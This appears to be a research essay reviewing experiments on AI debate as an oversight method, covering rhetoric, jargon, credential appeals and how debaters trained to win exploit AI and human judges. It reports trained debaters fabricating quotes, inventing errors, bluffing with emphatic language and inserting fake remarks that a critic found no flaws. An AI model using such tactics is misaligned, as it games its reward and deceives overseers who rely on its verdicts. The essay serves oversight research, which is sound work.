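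A debate about the story *Rx* may be a better example of what happens when the evidence doesn't settle the question. The debaters had to identify the specialties of two doctors, and neither of the available answers was right. One debater admitted this at once and tried to work out what the question's author had been thinking. The other said that this opponent was "grasping at straws" and that their speech was "all over the place". The judge, "deeply confused", gave 60% to the attacker's answer, "Unknown", which was the one marked correct. The judge again cited a lack of evidence for the other answer, so the attack may have had no effect, but it could have had one here because the evidence was inconclusive.

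None of these debaters claimed special expertise. They had little opportunity to, because participants couldn't see who their opponents were and both debaters could read the whole story. The experiment therefore provides almost no evidence about credential appeals. It may also understate how well insults work. Most of the judges had competitive debate experience, which probably makes people less impressed by bluster, and they worked with the people they were judging. Apart from *Rx*, the stories usually contained a passage that bore on the answer. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a later talk on this line of research, the speaker stresses that the result covers only one kind of task.

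An audience member at that talk asked whether rewarding debaters for winning would also teach them to manipulate people. The speaker replied that we have to rely on the other debater to point out manipulation, and that judges could refuse to accept arguments from anyone who isn't clearly debating in good faith. But in the debate about *Jupiter's Joke*, the dishonest debater made the accusation of bad faith, and the judge who acted on it chose the wrong answer.

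## Human judges and AI debaters

When people change tactics in a debate, they usually change their evidence too, so it's rarely possible to tell from a transcript what the tactic achieved by itself. With AI debaters, a researcher can more easily isolate the tactic's effect by having a model rewrite one side's speeches in a different style and leaving the other side's unchanged. Liu and colleagues did this in 2026 with 369 human judges. Their experiment appears to be the closest anyone has come to directly testing credential appeals in human-judged debates, although it covers only professional-sounding language. It didn't test competence attacks.

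### A detective debate with planted rhetoric

The debates were about four short mysteries with known solutions. In *The Diamond Necklace*, a necklace disappears from a bedroom during a cocktail party. The thief is Fiona Duncan, whose pointed heels leave dents in the carpet. The most plausible culprit among the innocent suspects is Colonel Barrow, whose suit has large pockets. One AI debater accused Duncan and the other accused Barrow. The judges didn't see the story and read only six speeches, in which each side recounted the facts, made its accusation and then answered the other side's. The instructions told debaters not to invent facts.

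For each story, the researchers produced one plain debate and 16 debates in which one side used one of four planted tactics in its accusation and rebuttal. The jargon debater described ordinary facts in legal or forensic terms to project authority. One sample sentence in the instructions calls a discrepancy in a witness's account a "localized temporal inconsistency". The anchoring debater kept returning to one fact from the opening. The fallacy debater relied on a reasoning error, such as pretending that only two explanations were possible. The verbose debater spoke longer by adding a second relevant reason with its own facts. Because this tactic adds substance as well as length, a judge could reasonably find the longer speech more convincing.

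Each participant judged one debate and earned $4.50, plus 50 cents for choosing the side that accused the real culprit. The researchers excluded people who failed a simple question about the story or read implausibly fast. That left 297 judges of manipulated debates and 72 judges of plain ones.

### How far the verdicts moved

Liu and colleagues used a statistical model that predicts how likely a judge is to side with the first speaker:

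log-odds of choosing the first speaker = α + βX

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. X is 1 if the first speaker uses a tactic, −1 if the second speaker does, and 0 in a plain debate. The model starts from the first speaker's log-odds of winning a plain debate, adds a fixed amount, β, when the first speaker uses a tactic, and subtracts β when the second speaker does. If the tactics had no effect, β would be zero.

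The estimates were 0.448 for α and 0.366 for β. With these values, the first speaker wins 69% of debates when using a tactic and 52% when the opponent uses one. The average shift toward the side using the tactic is half of that difference, or 8.6 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from 2.9 to 14.2 points, so the tactics very probably had an effect, though it could be fairly small.

In the plain debates, 71% of judges sided with the first speaker, whereas the model implies 61%. The first speaker therefore did slightly worse with a tactic than without one, and only the second speaker gained from using one. This may be chance, since only 72 people judged plain debates. It could also mean that rhetoric mainly helps a side that is otherwise losing. The comparison between the two manipulated groups is more reliable because each contains nearly 150 people.

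The tactics didn't make judges less accurate on average. Judges were right about 51% of the time in the plain debates and about 52% in the manipulated ones. We would expect this if a tactic helps whoever uses it, because the researchers planted tactics equally often on both sides. The tactics seem to have helped the wrong answer about as much as the right one. Judges were right about 60% of the time when the correct side used a tactic and about 43% when the incorrect side did, calculated from the published counts and assuming an even split.

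An accuracy of 51% also means that judges of the plain debates did no better than chance, so the rhetoric was tested where the evidence hadn't settled the question for most people. The researchers also kept the opponent's speeches unchanged, so nobody could translate the jargon into plain English or point out the fallacy. The experiment is good evidence that rhetoric can sway an unsure judge, but much weaker evidence about whether it still works after a rebuttal.

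Before any human judge saw the manipulated debates, the researchers also tested each one on six AI judges. They kept a debate only if at least one model switched toward the side with the tactic and none switched away, and otherwise generated a new version. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of rhetoric that had already worked on an AI judge, and ordinary jargon would presumably have a smaller effect. However, this selection makes the experiment a more realistic test of the risk in training, because training also keeps whatever works on the judge.

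### Jargon, and the tactics left out

The results for individual tactics are much less certain than the overall result.

| Tactic | Shift toward the side using it (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity, with an extra reason | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| Anchoring | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Jargon | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Fallacies | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |

None of these shifts is statistically significant by itself. Only 75 people judged debates with jargon, and an experiment of that size would detect a true shift of 7 points only about a quarter of the time. Liu and colleagues would have needed roughly 350 judges to have a good chance of detecting it. They also found no sign that the four tactics differed in strength. A shift of about 7 points is therefore a reasonable best guess for jargon, but the data are compatible with no effect or with one more than twice as large.

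The jargon debaters sounded professional without claiming any qualifications. A debater who says "I have specialist knowledge of planetary science" makes a different kind of appeal. It is easier to understand than jargon but also easier to distrust, so it might work better or worse.

The fallacy debates didn't include personal attacks or appeals to authority. The seven fallacies were hasty generalization, straw man, false dilemma, assuming that an earlier event caused a later one, treating a minor wrong as equal to a serious one, begging the question, and the genetic fallacy. The genetic fallacy, which rejects a claim because of where it came from, is the closest to a competence attack. But the example in the instructions attacks the source of a piece of evidence rather than the opposing debater's ability. It dismisses a forensic procedure because insurers had funded the laboratory that developed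 it.

The quality check also discouraged insults. An AI model scored each side out of 30, with up to five points for respectful, non-abusive conduct, and a debate passed only if both sides scored at least 27. A debater with full marks for everything else could still reach 27 with two points for conduct, but open mockery would have made a debate less likely to pass.

### Judges who noticed the rhetoric

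After giving their verdicts, the judges said which side seemed more biased in its style or reasoning. The 88 who correctly named the side with the planted tactic had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges. Liu and colleagues suggest that recognising a tactic may lead people to discount it.

That is plausible, but judges answered the question after giving their verdict. Someone who has just rejected a side may be readier to call it biased, which would produce the same pattern even if nobody had noticed the tactic while reading. Judges were also poor at spotting the tactics. Biased behavior was reported by 49% of judges in the plain debates, almost as many as the 55% in the manipulated ones. Only six of the 75 judges who read jargon identified both the side using it and the type of tactic. People who said they were familiar with the tactic were no better at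 resisting it.

Correctly identifying which side used jargon also didn't make judges more accurate. Judges who did so were right about the debate 52% of the time, and the others 51%. This is expected, because the researchers gave jargon to correct and incorrect sides equally often, so it was no evidence of which side was correct (a likelihood ratio of 1). Punishing jargon would help only if dishonest debaters used it more often than honest ones, and this experiment can't show whether they do because the researchers assigned the tactics.

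### Physical evidence and speaking order

Liu and colleagues also analysed 242 written explanations of verdicts. Judges who gave physical evidence as their main reason were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for other judges. Telling judges to concentrate on physical evidence might therefore help.

However, 53 of the 56 judges who cited physical evidence had read one of two stories. In the story about a missing quarterback, these judges were right less often than the others (63% against 76%). The advantage came almost entirely from *The Diamond Necklace*, where they were right 85% of the time and the others 25%. In that story, the dents in the carpet point to the thief, so a judge who cited them had usually accepted the correct side's best argument. In a story with misleading physical evidence, relying on it could lead judges to the wrong answer. Judges who relied on physical evidence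 also sided with the manipulated debater 69% of the time, so it gave no visible protection against the tactics.

Judges were right 63% of the time when the correct side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In plain debates the gap was wider, at 75% against 32%. Liu and colleagues interpret this as an advantage of going first, but the debater accusing the real culprit always spoke first in two of the stories and second in the other two. The gap could equally mean that the stories where that debater spoke first were easier to judge.

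There is some reason to think order played a part. On the website that published the mysteries, readers found one story in each pair easy and were more divided on the other. But being sure would require running each story in both orders. The main result doesn't have this problem, because every tactic appeared on both sides of every story.

### When more persuasive debaters help the judge

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* that judges did better as debaters became more persuasive, the opposite of what we might expect if rhetoric moves verdicts. As in the study by Michael and colleagues, judges answered questions about science fiction stories they couldn't read, but here the debaters were AI models of the time. Judges saw the arguments and any verified quotes. Human judges answered 60% of the questions correctly with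 no help, 78% after a consultancy and 88% after a debate.

To make a debater more persuasive, Khan and colleagues had it write several versions of each argument, 16 in the main experiments. Another model, which couldn't see the story and wasn't told which answer was correct, chose the version most likely to convince the judge. The researchers then ran a tournament between 20 debaters and rated them with Elo, the rating system used in chess.

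Debaters were more persuasive when they argued for the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for higher-rated debaters. When two copies of the same debater faced each other, judges were right more often if the debater was strong. In consultancy, by contrast, selecting the most persuasive arguments helped dishonest consultants more than honest ones, so judges became less accurate.

The judges in these comparisons were AI models, and there is less evidence from human judges. Human judges were less accurate with two lower-rated debaters, but those debaters were different models and argued about different questions. In the human trials with GPT-4 debaters, judges' accuracy in ordinary debates stayed between 86% and 92%, even though the first of these trials used no selection. Together, the human results are good evidence that this amount of selection did little harm, but only suggestive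 evidence that it helped.

The contents of the winning arguments probably explain much of the difference between debate and consultancy. Stronger debaters tended to use more and longer verified quotes, and weaker debaters were more likely to make quotes up. In another test with AI judges, Khan and colleagues let debaters use only quotes, only arguments, or both. Judges were most accurate with quotes alone and least accurate with arguments alone, so it seems that quotes helped the honest side and arguments in the debaters' own words helped the dishonest side. Of the 16 human judges who filled in a feedback form, 81% said they relied mostly on quotes.

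Khan and colleagues also read every transcript in which a human judge chose the wrong answer. In debates, the most common problem was the honest debater's poor choice of quotes, which contributed to 67% of the mistakes. Honest debaters failed to answer their opponents properly in 26%, and judges misread or overlooked something in 25%. These findings resemble those from debates between people. But the researchers had no category for style, jargon or attacks on the opponent, so these figures don't show that such tactics were harmless.

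The choice of models may also have made lying look harder than it is. Their training encouraged honesty, and they often conceded when assigned the wrong answer. Khan and colleagues adjusted the instructions to reduce these concessions, but a model more willing to deceive might have gained more from having the best of its 16 arguments selected. This selection is also a mild form of pressure compared with reinforcement learning, which changes the debater itself.

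AI judges rated one of the two weaker debaters well above the other, but human judges were about equally accurate with both. This suggests that people and AI models differ in what persuades them. Tactics that pass Liu and colleagues' screening with AI judges may therefore be weaker with people, and some tactics that work on people may fail it.

### A scholarly tone on both sides

On public controversies, a judge often has no verified quotes and must rely on claims about what scientific studies found. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate in this setting in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with skeptical ones, and had GPT-4o debate whether specific claims were true. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks.

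Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% before the debates to 70.1% afterwards. In consultancies, it fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. The difference between the two formats came mainly from judges with mainstream views, whose accuracy fell by about 7 points in consultancies and rose by about 7 in debates. Skeptical judges improved in both formats, and debate's advantage for them could easily be due to chance.

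In consultancies, where judges heard only one speaker, about 60% of judges with mainstream views who started with the right answer changed their minds after a consultant argued for the wrong one. In debates, only about 13% of such judges ended up wrong. The dishonest debater could cite the same kind of sources as the consultant, but the judge also heard from an opponent with a reason to dispute them.

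Rahman and colleagues asked two AI models to identify the persuasion strategies in each session, and counted a strategy only if both found it. The most common strategy in debates was presenting conflicting evidence, which appeared for 67% of claims. Pointing out inconsistencies or fallacies appeared for 7% to 8%. Attempts to build rapport, arouse empathy or tell stories were rare. This is mildly reassuring about what AI debaters do without special training, but the reported categories include neither competence attacks nor credential appeals. The researchers also didn't test which strategies won, so a rare strategy could still have been effective.

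The instructions make it especially hard to learn about credential appeals from these debates. They described each debater as an "expert", called for a "scholarly yet assertive tone" with cited sources, and listed expert opinions among the kinds of evidence that judges value. Because both sides had the same instructions, any advantage from sounding scholarly would largely have cancelled out. Citations are also hard to interpret, because they let judges check a claim but may also impress judges who never open the source.

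In a separate test, the researchers replaced the human judges with AI models playing people with the same backgrounds and beliefs. The AI judges were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters knew who they were trying to persuade and 77.3% when they didn't. Letting both debaters tailor their arguments therefore didn't appear to make the judges less accurate, though real people might react differently.

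### Science questions with nothing to quote

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, gave judges less to check. The debaters had no hidden source text from which to supply verified quotes, and they argued about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. Both debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, a much newer model than those in the 2024 and 2025 experiments. The study had 507 participants across all conditions, some of which used groups of judges.

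The researchers wanted to know whether debate could correct a mistaken belief, so they recruited roughly equal numbers of people with true and false general beliefs about each subject. For example, someone who believes that supersonic airliners have never existed would probably also accept that US policy in the 1970s was about exploratory research, when it actually restricted an existing market. Each participant chose between two such specific claims, read a debate with three short speeches per side, and chose again. Everyone judged only one debate, so nobody could learn the debaters' habits from earlier ones.

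For people judging alone, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is statistically significant. Consultancy didn't help, with accuracy going from 51.3% to 48.8%. In another version, people read a debate on one claim and then answered a question about a different claim on the same subject. They were right 58.4% of the time, which isn't significantly better than chance.

The improvement is encouraging, but it is easy to read too much into it. The percentages fit groups of 92 people for debate and 80 for consultancy. The debate group started 10 points lower, so it had more mistakes to correct. Its final accuracy was only 9 points higher than the consultancy group's, and with groups this small a gap of that size could easily arise by chance. Even the 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing, since about one in six groups of 92 people tossing coins would end up at least that far from 50%. Debate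 seems to have moved people away from a false belief without making them reliable judges of the question. (Combining the votes of several judges brought accuracy to about 65%.)

In Carro and colleagues' study, human judges improved when a strong model argued for the wrong answer and the judges had no quotes to rely on. The study didn't classify the debaters' tactics, so it provides no direct evidence about insults or credentials.

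Judges' confidence also predicted their accuracy better in some experiments than in others. In Khan and colleagues' ordinary debates, verdicts given with at least 75% confidence were right 94% of the time. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, judges that confident were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges in the same pool. But in the detective debates, people who gave one of the two highest confidence ratings were right less than half the time, and more confident judges were slightly more likely to side with the planted tactic. Judges don't seem to notice when rhetoric has made them confident, though they may know when a quote has settled a question.

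### How debate can help while rhetoric still moves verdicts

These results can all be true because the experiments compared different things. Liu and colleagues changed how one side presented its case and kept the opponent's speeches the same. The other researchers compared verdicts after a debate with verdicts after a consultancy or before any argument, and in their debates both sides could use whatever rhetoric they liked. A simple extension of Liu and colleagues' model can describe both kinds of experiment:

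log-odds of a correct verdict = E + R(honest) − R(dishonest)

E is the effect of the evidence on the judge, including any damage the debaters do to each other's claims. The two R terms are the effects of each debater's rhetoric. If the debaters are copies of one model with the same instructions, the R terms should be roughly equal and cancel. Debate then helps as long as E favors the truth, even if every judge is susceptible to rhetoric. In a consultancy, nobody opposes the speaker, so a dishonest consultant can choose the evidence as well as the style.

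The table applies this formula to four levels of accuracy. Three roughly match results from Carro and colleagues, Rahman and colleagues, and Khan and colleagues, and the fourth represents a judge with no useful evidence. In each case, the tactic is assumed to change the log-odds by 0.366, the average that Liu and colleagues estimated.

| Accuracy when rhetoric is equal | If only the honest debater uses the tactic | If only the dishonest debater uses it |
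|---|---|---|
| 50% | 59% | 41% |
| 58% | 66% | 49% |
| 70% | 77% | 62% |
| 88% | 91% | 84% |

With verified quotes, a tactic used only by the dishonest debater would lower judges' accuracy by about 4 points, and debate would still be much better than no help. On the science questions, the same tactic would erase judges' advantage over guessing. These figures are illustrations, since nobody has measured the same tactic at different levels of evidence. The persuasion experiments suggest the effect might shrink faster than it does in these figures as the evidence becomes clearer, because careful readers of an unambiguous message paid little attention to who had written it.

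The formula also ignores what a debater has to leave out to use a tactic. In the detective debates, jargon displaced nothing, because the researchers kept the debater's facts and changed only the wording. In a debate with a strict word limit, a sentence about the opponent's incompetence or the debater's own expertise takes space from other material, and an honest debater with a decisive quote would usually do worse by replacing it with such a sentence.

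This may be why selecting for persuasiveness helped AI judges in Khan and colleagues' debates. The judges could trust verified quotes, so the most persuasive version of an honest argument was often the one with the best quote. Judges who can't check anything may struggle to tell a better quote from a more impressive tone, so selection could favor either.

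## What debaters learn when they are trained to win

Reinforcement learning makes whatever earned a high reward in one batch of debates more likely in the next. A bias that barely affects any single verdict can therefore eventually determine how the debater argues.

### How a small bias becomes a habit

Suppose a debater calls its opponent incompetent in 1% of its speeches, and those speeches win 55% of the time instead of the usual 50%. In a simplified model of training, the odds that a speech contains the insult grow like this:

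odds after t steps = starting odds × e^(ηδt)

Here δ is the extra reward that the insult earns (0.05), and η is the learning rate, which determines how much each step changes the debater. If η is 1, 60% of speeches contain the insult after 100 steps and more than 99% do after 200. Halving the judge's bias would double the number of steps this takes, but the debater would still end up using the insult in nearly every speech.

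In real training, a debater can't learn a tactic that it never tries, many training methods penalise it for moving too far from the original model, and an insult takes up space in a short speech. But an insult has the advantage over a good argument that it fits any question. Kenton and colleagues found some evidence that this matters. When they cut their set of training problems to a fifth, performance on unseen problems fell much more for a model trained on true answers than for one trained to convince a judge. They suggest that a judge makes similar errors on all sorts of questions, whereas mathematical skill is more specific to each one.

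### Training with and without an opponent

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the most informative experiment so far on debate training in August 2026. One model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class served as both the generator, which solved competition-style mathematics problems, and the critic, which argued that the generator's solution was wrong. Nobody assigned the generator a wrong answer to defend. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then judged whether the generator's final answer was correct. The judge stayed the same throughout training and could solve about two thirds of the problems by itself. The generator started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

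For comparison, the researchers trained one generator with the judge but no critic. This setup resembles consultancy, except that the generator picks its own answer. They trained another generator on the true answers, as an approximate upper limit.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on unseen problems |
|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge, with critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

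Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the gap between the other two methods (2.1 of 4.7 points). This gain is modest, and the researchers acknowledge that their statistics overstate its certainty by treating repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

The critic mattered more after accuracy peaked. Without a critic, the generator's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, and the judge became steadily worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. With a critic, the judge's performance stayed stable for much longer and the generator kept most of its accuracy. Developers who don't have the true answers can't tell when accuracy peaks, so they can't simply stop training then.

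The generator without an opponent learned something close to a credential appeal. It used authoritative language, relied on shortcuts it hadn't justified, and sometimes declared that the problem was flawed. It also added comments to its own solutions as if the judge or an imaginary critic had written them. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%.

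One example was a problem about how many orders a secretary, who types letters from the top of a pile, could type them in after lunch. The generator wrongly assumed that the last letter would arrive before the secretary typed anything else, and answered 128 instead of 704. It surrounded this answer with made-up remarks that the logic was sound and the critic could find no flaws. The judge accepted the answer despite instructions to ignore persuasive language. During training, the judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

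When the researchers trained a critic alongside the generator, the generator still took shortcuts but developed the other tricks less. The researchers don't fully understand why. One plausible reason is that a confident tone helps less when an opponent can point to the step it was obscuring.

The critic mostly learned to point out steps that the generator had skipped or hadn't justified, which the judge found convincing. It also learned to quibble about the wording of problems, such as whether a number had to be real, but this rarely won a majority of the judge's votes. Early in training the critic often conceded that a solution was correct, but by the end it rarely did. It learned the same behavior whether its instructions asked for honesty or for the strongest case against the solution.

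### What a careless judge teaches

The researchers then weakened the judge by no longer letting it reason before its verdict and by limiting its explanation to fewer than 50 words. The judge was easily swayed, and the critic now relied mainly on bluffing. It made up quotations, falsely claimed that the generator had misread the problem, and used bold type and capitals for emphasis. Its valid criticisms were mostly about copying mistakes.

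Of the results from the training experiments, this comes closest to showing a debater learning competence attacks. But a false charge of misreading is also a specific claim, and the judge had both the problem and the solution. A careful judge could have checked the charge and rejected it, as the normal judge did with one of the critic's bluffs in a published example. If the judge doesn't check, the critic is penalized no more for a false accusation than for a true one.

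With an extra turn to reply, the generator trained by the weakened judge became much more accurate, nearly matching one trained by the normal judge with a single critique. The judge also paid more attention to mathematical details. The normal judge gained nothing from the extra turn. However, the generator used its reply to attack the critic in accusatory language, with bold type and capitals of its own. Kenton and colleagues call the better judgments a tentative reason for optimism but say neither player behaved as they had hoped.

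In an example from partway through this training, the critic urged the judge to look closely at a piece of calculus but named no error. The generator explained the calculus again, accused the critic of misrepresenting its argument, and called the criticism "baseless". The judge correctly sided with the generator. Since the explanation and the accusation came in the same reply, we can't tell whether the accusation helped persuade the judge.

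Another test gives clearer evidence that the critic bluffed because bluffing was rewarded. The researchers told some generators to give convincing wrong answers, but training made them solve the problems instead, since correct answers were easier to defend. The researchers also told some critics to mislead the weakened judge. These critics invented arithmetic errors, and training did not stop them, because the judge kept believing them. Similarly, a debater might stay polite or honest only as long as that helps it win.

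The critic seems to have had more trouble convincing the judge than recognizing wrong solutions. When the researchers used the true answers to reward it for classifying solutions as right or wrong, it learned to do this reasonably well. When they instead rewarded it for convincing the normal judge of the truth, it improved only slowly. They think the judge may have been too hard to persuade, or its verdicts too noisy. With such a judge, a critic may recognize that a solution is wrong and still learn to make exaggerated objections more easily than accurate ones.

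### Word limits and their cost

In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques because the judge favored long answers, and it soon won almost every debate. The researchers therefore limited critiques and replies to 50, 100 or 150 words and deducted reward in proportion to any excess. Training was stable under all three limits, but at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and emphatic and sometimes dominated the debate. The generator's accuracy still held up.

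The word limits also prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error properly. In one published debate, the critic needed about 70 words to show that a solution's supposed minimum was a value the expression could never take. A 50-word limit would have ruled out that critique as written but allowed a bluff such as "Alice misread the problem." The researchers regard finding a less restrictive solution as an essential next step.

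### When most solutions are already correct

Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with a concurrent experiment in which a generator and a critic also argued about mathematics before a weaker AI judge. The generator became more accurate there too, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. It used harsh, emotive language to declare correct solutions incomplete or inadequate. In a version with more turns, it agreed with the solution and then argued against it in the final speech, when the generator could no longer reply. The judge rejected a growing number of correct solutions.

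The most important difference may be how hard the problems were. In the concurrent experiment, the model could already solve most of them, and the researchers had to restrict its reasoning to leave room for improvement. A critic who raises only genuine errors can win at most 5% of debates before a perfect judge if 95% of solutions are correct, and up to 25% if 75% are correct. Easy problems therefore give training very few honest wins to reinforce, while the critic can raise a false objection in every debate.

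A better judge delayed the problem but didn't prevent it. Speaking last probably helped the critic, but that can't be the whole explanation, since the critic also spoke last in the main DeepMind debates. The two experiments also differed in their models and training methods, so nobody can yet say how much each difference mattered.

The generator kept improving even as the judge got worse, because its training only requires the judge to accept correct solutions more often than incorrect ones. If the judge accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of incorrect ones, the generator is still rewarded more often for being correct. Spurious attacks may therefore do limited damage when debate serves only to train the generator. They would do much more damage to someone relying on the verdicts, because the judge in this example would reject four out of five correct solutions.

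### Debates about stories

Earlier debate training used the hidden-story questions that Michael and colleagues had used with people. Anthropic's *Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes training versions of Claude 2 to argue for either of two answers. The reward depended on how strongly the judge, another model, favored one answer over the other. The debaters became more convincing, but there was no strong sign that better debaters made the judge more accurate. The judge was much less accurate when one debater was stronger than the other, though the drop was smaller after the judge was also trained.

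Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, had more success with a small model, Llama 3 8B. The model wrote two alternative speeches for the same side, and training made it favor the one that left the judge more confident in that side. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo trained on human verdicts. Over the debater's training, its win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points.

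The debater also learned to use about twice as many quoted words. A consultant trained in the same way used 70% fewer, though that figure is uncertain. Nearly everything it quoted in its second speech repeated quotes from its first. The researchers also showed both models' arguments to a different judge, GPT-4o. The two judges agreed almost perfectly on which versions of the debater were more persuasive (a correlation of 0.98) but much less on the consultants (0.51). The consultant had apparently learned tricks that worked mainly on the judge used in its training.

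To find out why debate helped, Arnesen and colleagues compared four ways of presenting the arguments.

| Format | What the judge reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | One side | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | Each side separately, with the two results averaged | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Both sides together, neither having seen the other | 75% |
| Debate | Both sides together, with replies | 77% |

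Most of the improvement came from seeing both sides, and little from the replies. Judges were just as accurate when each debater gave only one speech. If replies hardly affect the verdict, an attack made in a reply can't affect it much either, so this experiment gave competence attacks little chance to work. In one published debate, both copies of the model began their replies by saying the other's argument was "based on a misinterpretation" of a character's words. When both sides make the same charge, the judge can use only the quotes to decide between them.

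Showing a judge two answers may be less useful during training. Kenton and colleagues rewarded whichever of two solutions the judge preferred, without any critic, and the generator learned to exploit the judge even faster than when the judge saw one solution at a time.

### Selecting arguments instead of training

In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026), Gould and colleagues at the research group Arcadia Alignment looked for a way to study the same pressures with less compute. They generated 50 solutions to each problem, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. They then calculated what would happen if each player submitted whichever of several attempts the judge rated highest. The main debater was Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the judges were weaker models. The 28 main problems covered programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs.

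On the programming problems, choosing the solutions the judge liked best made the generator win more often but become less accurate. Adding a critic removed this effect. Choosing the critic's best attempts made no measurable difference to the generator's accuracy. Letting the generator reply helped on the programming problems and puzzles but hurt on the proofs.

An ordinary critic, with no training to win, may not be enough, despite what these results seem to suggest. When Kenton and colleagues tried a fixed critic in preliminary training runs, it did no better than having no critic, or even worse. The results may differ because a generator in training can learn habits that beat a fixed critic on every problem, while selection only picks among the attempts at one problem. Arcadia Alignment warns that its method could miss tricks that work on every question. Selection is also bad at finding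 rare tactics. If one speech in a thousand contains an insult, only about 1% of sets of ten speeches will include one, however well insults work.

Critics in the experiment could also lose credibility without being attacked. They had no private space to think, so they often raised and withdrew several supposed flaws before finding a real one. By then, the researchers note, the judge would be very suspicious.

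Apparent precision could be persuasive too. One wrong solution used a formula for how long a random walk takes to visit every point. In one critique, the critic failed to find a case where the formula broke down, and the judge remained 59% confident in the solution. Another critique lowered this to zero with the example of a walk that starts at the middle of three points in a row. The formula gave an average of 6 steps to visit both ends, and the critic said the correct number was 4. The critic was right that the formula was wrong, but the correct number is 5, because the walk takes one step to the first end, one back, and an average of three more to reach the other end. The judge had to answer with a single word, and either missed this error or disregarded it.

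### Claimed expertise and AI judges

Whether training produces credential appeals depends partly on how well they work on the judge. Researchers have measured this mostly by adding signs of authority to answers that an AI model then grades. In an early example, *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (2024), Chen and colleagues added fake references to answers presented in pairs, according to *Belief in Authority* (2026). *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) reports that their comparison of human and AI judges found a weakness for authority cues and attractive formatting.

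*The Silent Judge* (2025) tested labels instead of references. The researchers told a judge that a person had written one answer and an AI the other, then swapped the labels. On creative writing, the swap changed how often GPT-4o chose the first answer by 16 percentage points, and how often a Gemini model did by 22 points. In tests that also included the label "expert", it helped an answer even more than "human" did. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) reports the same ranking and finds that judges' explanations hardly ever mention the label, so reading an AI judge's reasons is a poor way to find out whether a credential influenced it.

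*Who Endorsed It?* (2026) found that the bias toward authority persisted even when questions had a fixed answer. It tested endorsements of right and wrong answers in mathematics, law and medicine from people with four levels of claimed expertise. Access to evidence doesn't necessarily remove the bias either. In one example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a judge could inspect a computer system to see whether an AI agent had moved a database correctly. The judge confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived, which should have settled the matter. But after reading a false assessment attributed to an expert, it scored the work 0.70 and failed it, compared with 0.99 without the assessment.

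Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, tested seven models on about 220,000 prompts and found that adding a citation, real or invented, led to more errors. Errors rose most, by 3 to 22 percentage points, when an invented citation accompanied a true claim. Simple deference doesn't obviously explain this, since a model that deferred to the citation would accept the true claim. The prestige of the venue made almost no difference, and legal claims were less affected than others.

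As in the experiments with people, the researchers usually supplied the credential themselves, so these tests probably exaggerate what a debater could gain by claiming expertise. Some tests also change several things at once. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026), for example, adds invented citations and scholarly jargon to wrong answers while making the right answers sound casual or hesitant. A judge who picks the wrong answer may be impressed by its citations or put off by the right answer's tone. *Belief in Authority* objects that planted cues are unrealistic and that most studies measure a single response, so they can't show how the bias develops over an exchange.

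### From AI judges to people

Some of what these debaters learned probably wouldn't work on people. A human judge who reads "the judge is convinced" in a solution will know that the debater wrote it, and might well find it suspicious. People may also punish rudeness, as voters do, and remember a debater who has bluffed before, whereas the AI judges in the mathematics experiments started every debate afresh and never learned from their mistakes.

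Other weaknesses may be worse in human judges. A person can't read a long proof eight times and cast eight independent votes, and may find the proof harder to follow than an AI judge would. Kenton and colleagues add that their judge and debater had similar designs and training data, so people overseeing a much more capable AI could fail in different ways. They also point out that mathematics has definite answers. On vaguer questions, a judge may find it much harder to tell a sound argument from a merely plausible one.

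Arnesen and colleagues' results give a little more reason to think that tactics learned in debate would carry over, since the debater's persuasiveness transferred almost perfectly to a second judge. But both judges were OpenAI models, and Khan and colleagues had already found that AI judges ranked two weak debaters differently than people did.

AI judges may matter even if people make the final decisions. Training requires far more verdicts than people could give, so developers are likely to use a model as the judge, perhaps one trained on human verdicts. The debater will then learn whatever works on that model. A human judge may later face a debater that habitually bluffs or claims authority, even if no person would have rewarded it for doing so.

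## Rules on what debaters may win with

A debater learns to bluff only if bluffing works on the judge, and the rules of the debate partly determine what works. Researchers have proposed several rules meant to reward checkable evidence more than a good impression. Most experiments used more than one of these rules at once, so it is usually hard to say how much each one contributes.

### Verified quotes

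In debates about a hidden text, a debater marks a passage as a quotation and software compares it with the source. In the system that Khan and colleagues used, the passage had to match the text exactly, apart from minor formatting. The judge saw it labelled as verified or unverified. The software didn't check words that a debater only put in quotation marks, and *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) told its AI judges not to trust those either. In the study by Michael and colleagues, judges also had a side panel that showed the quotes in the order they appear in the story.

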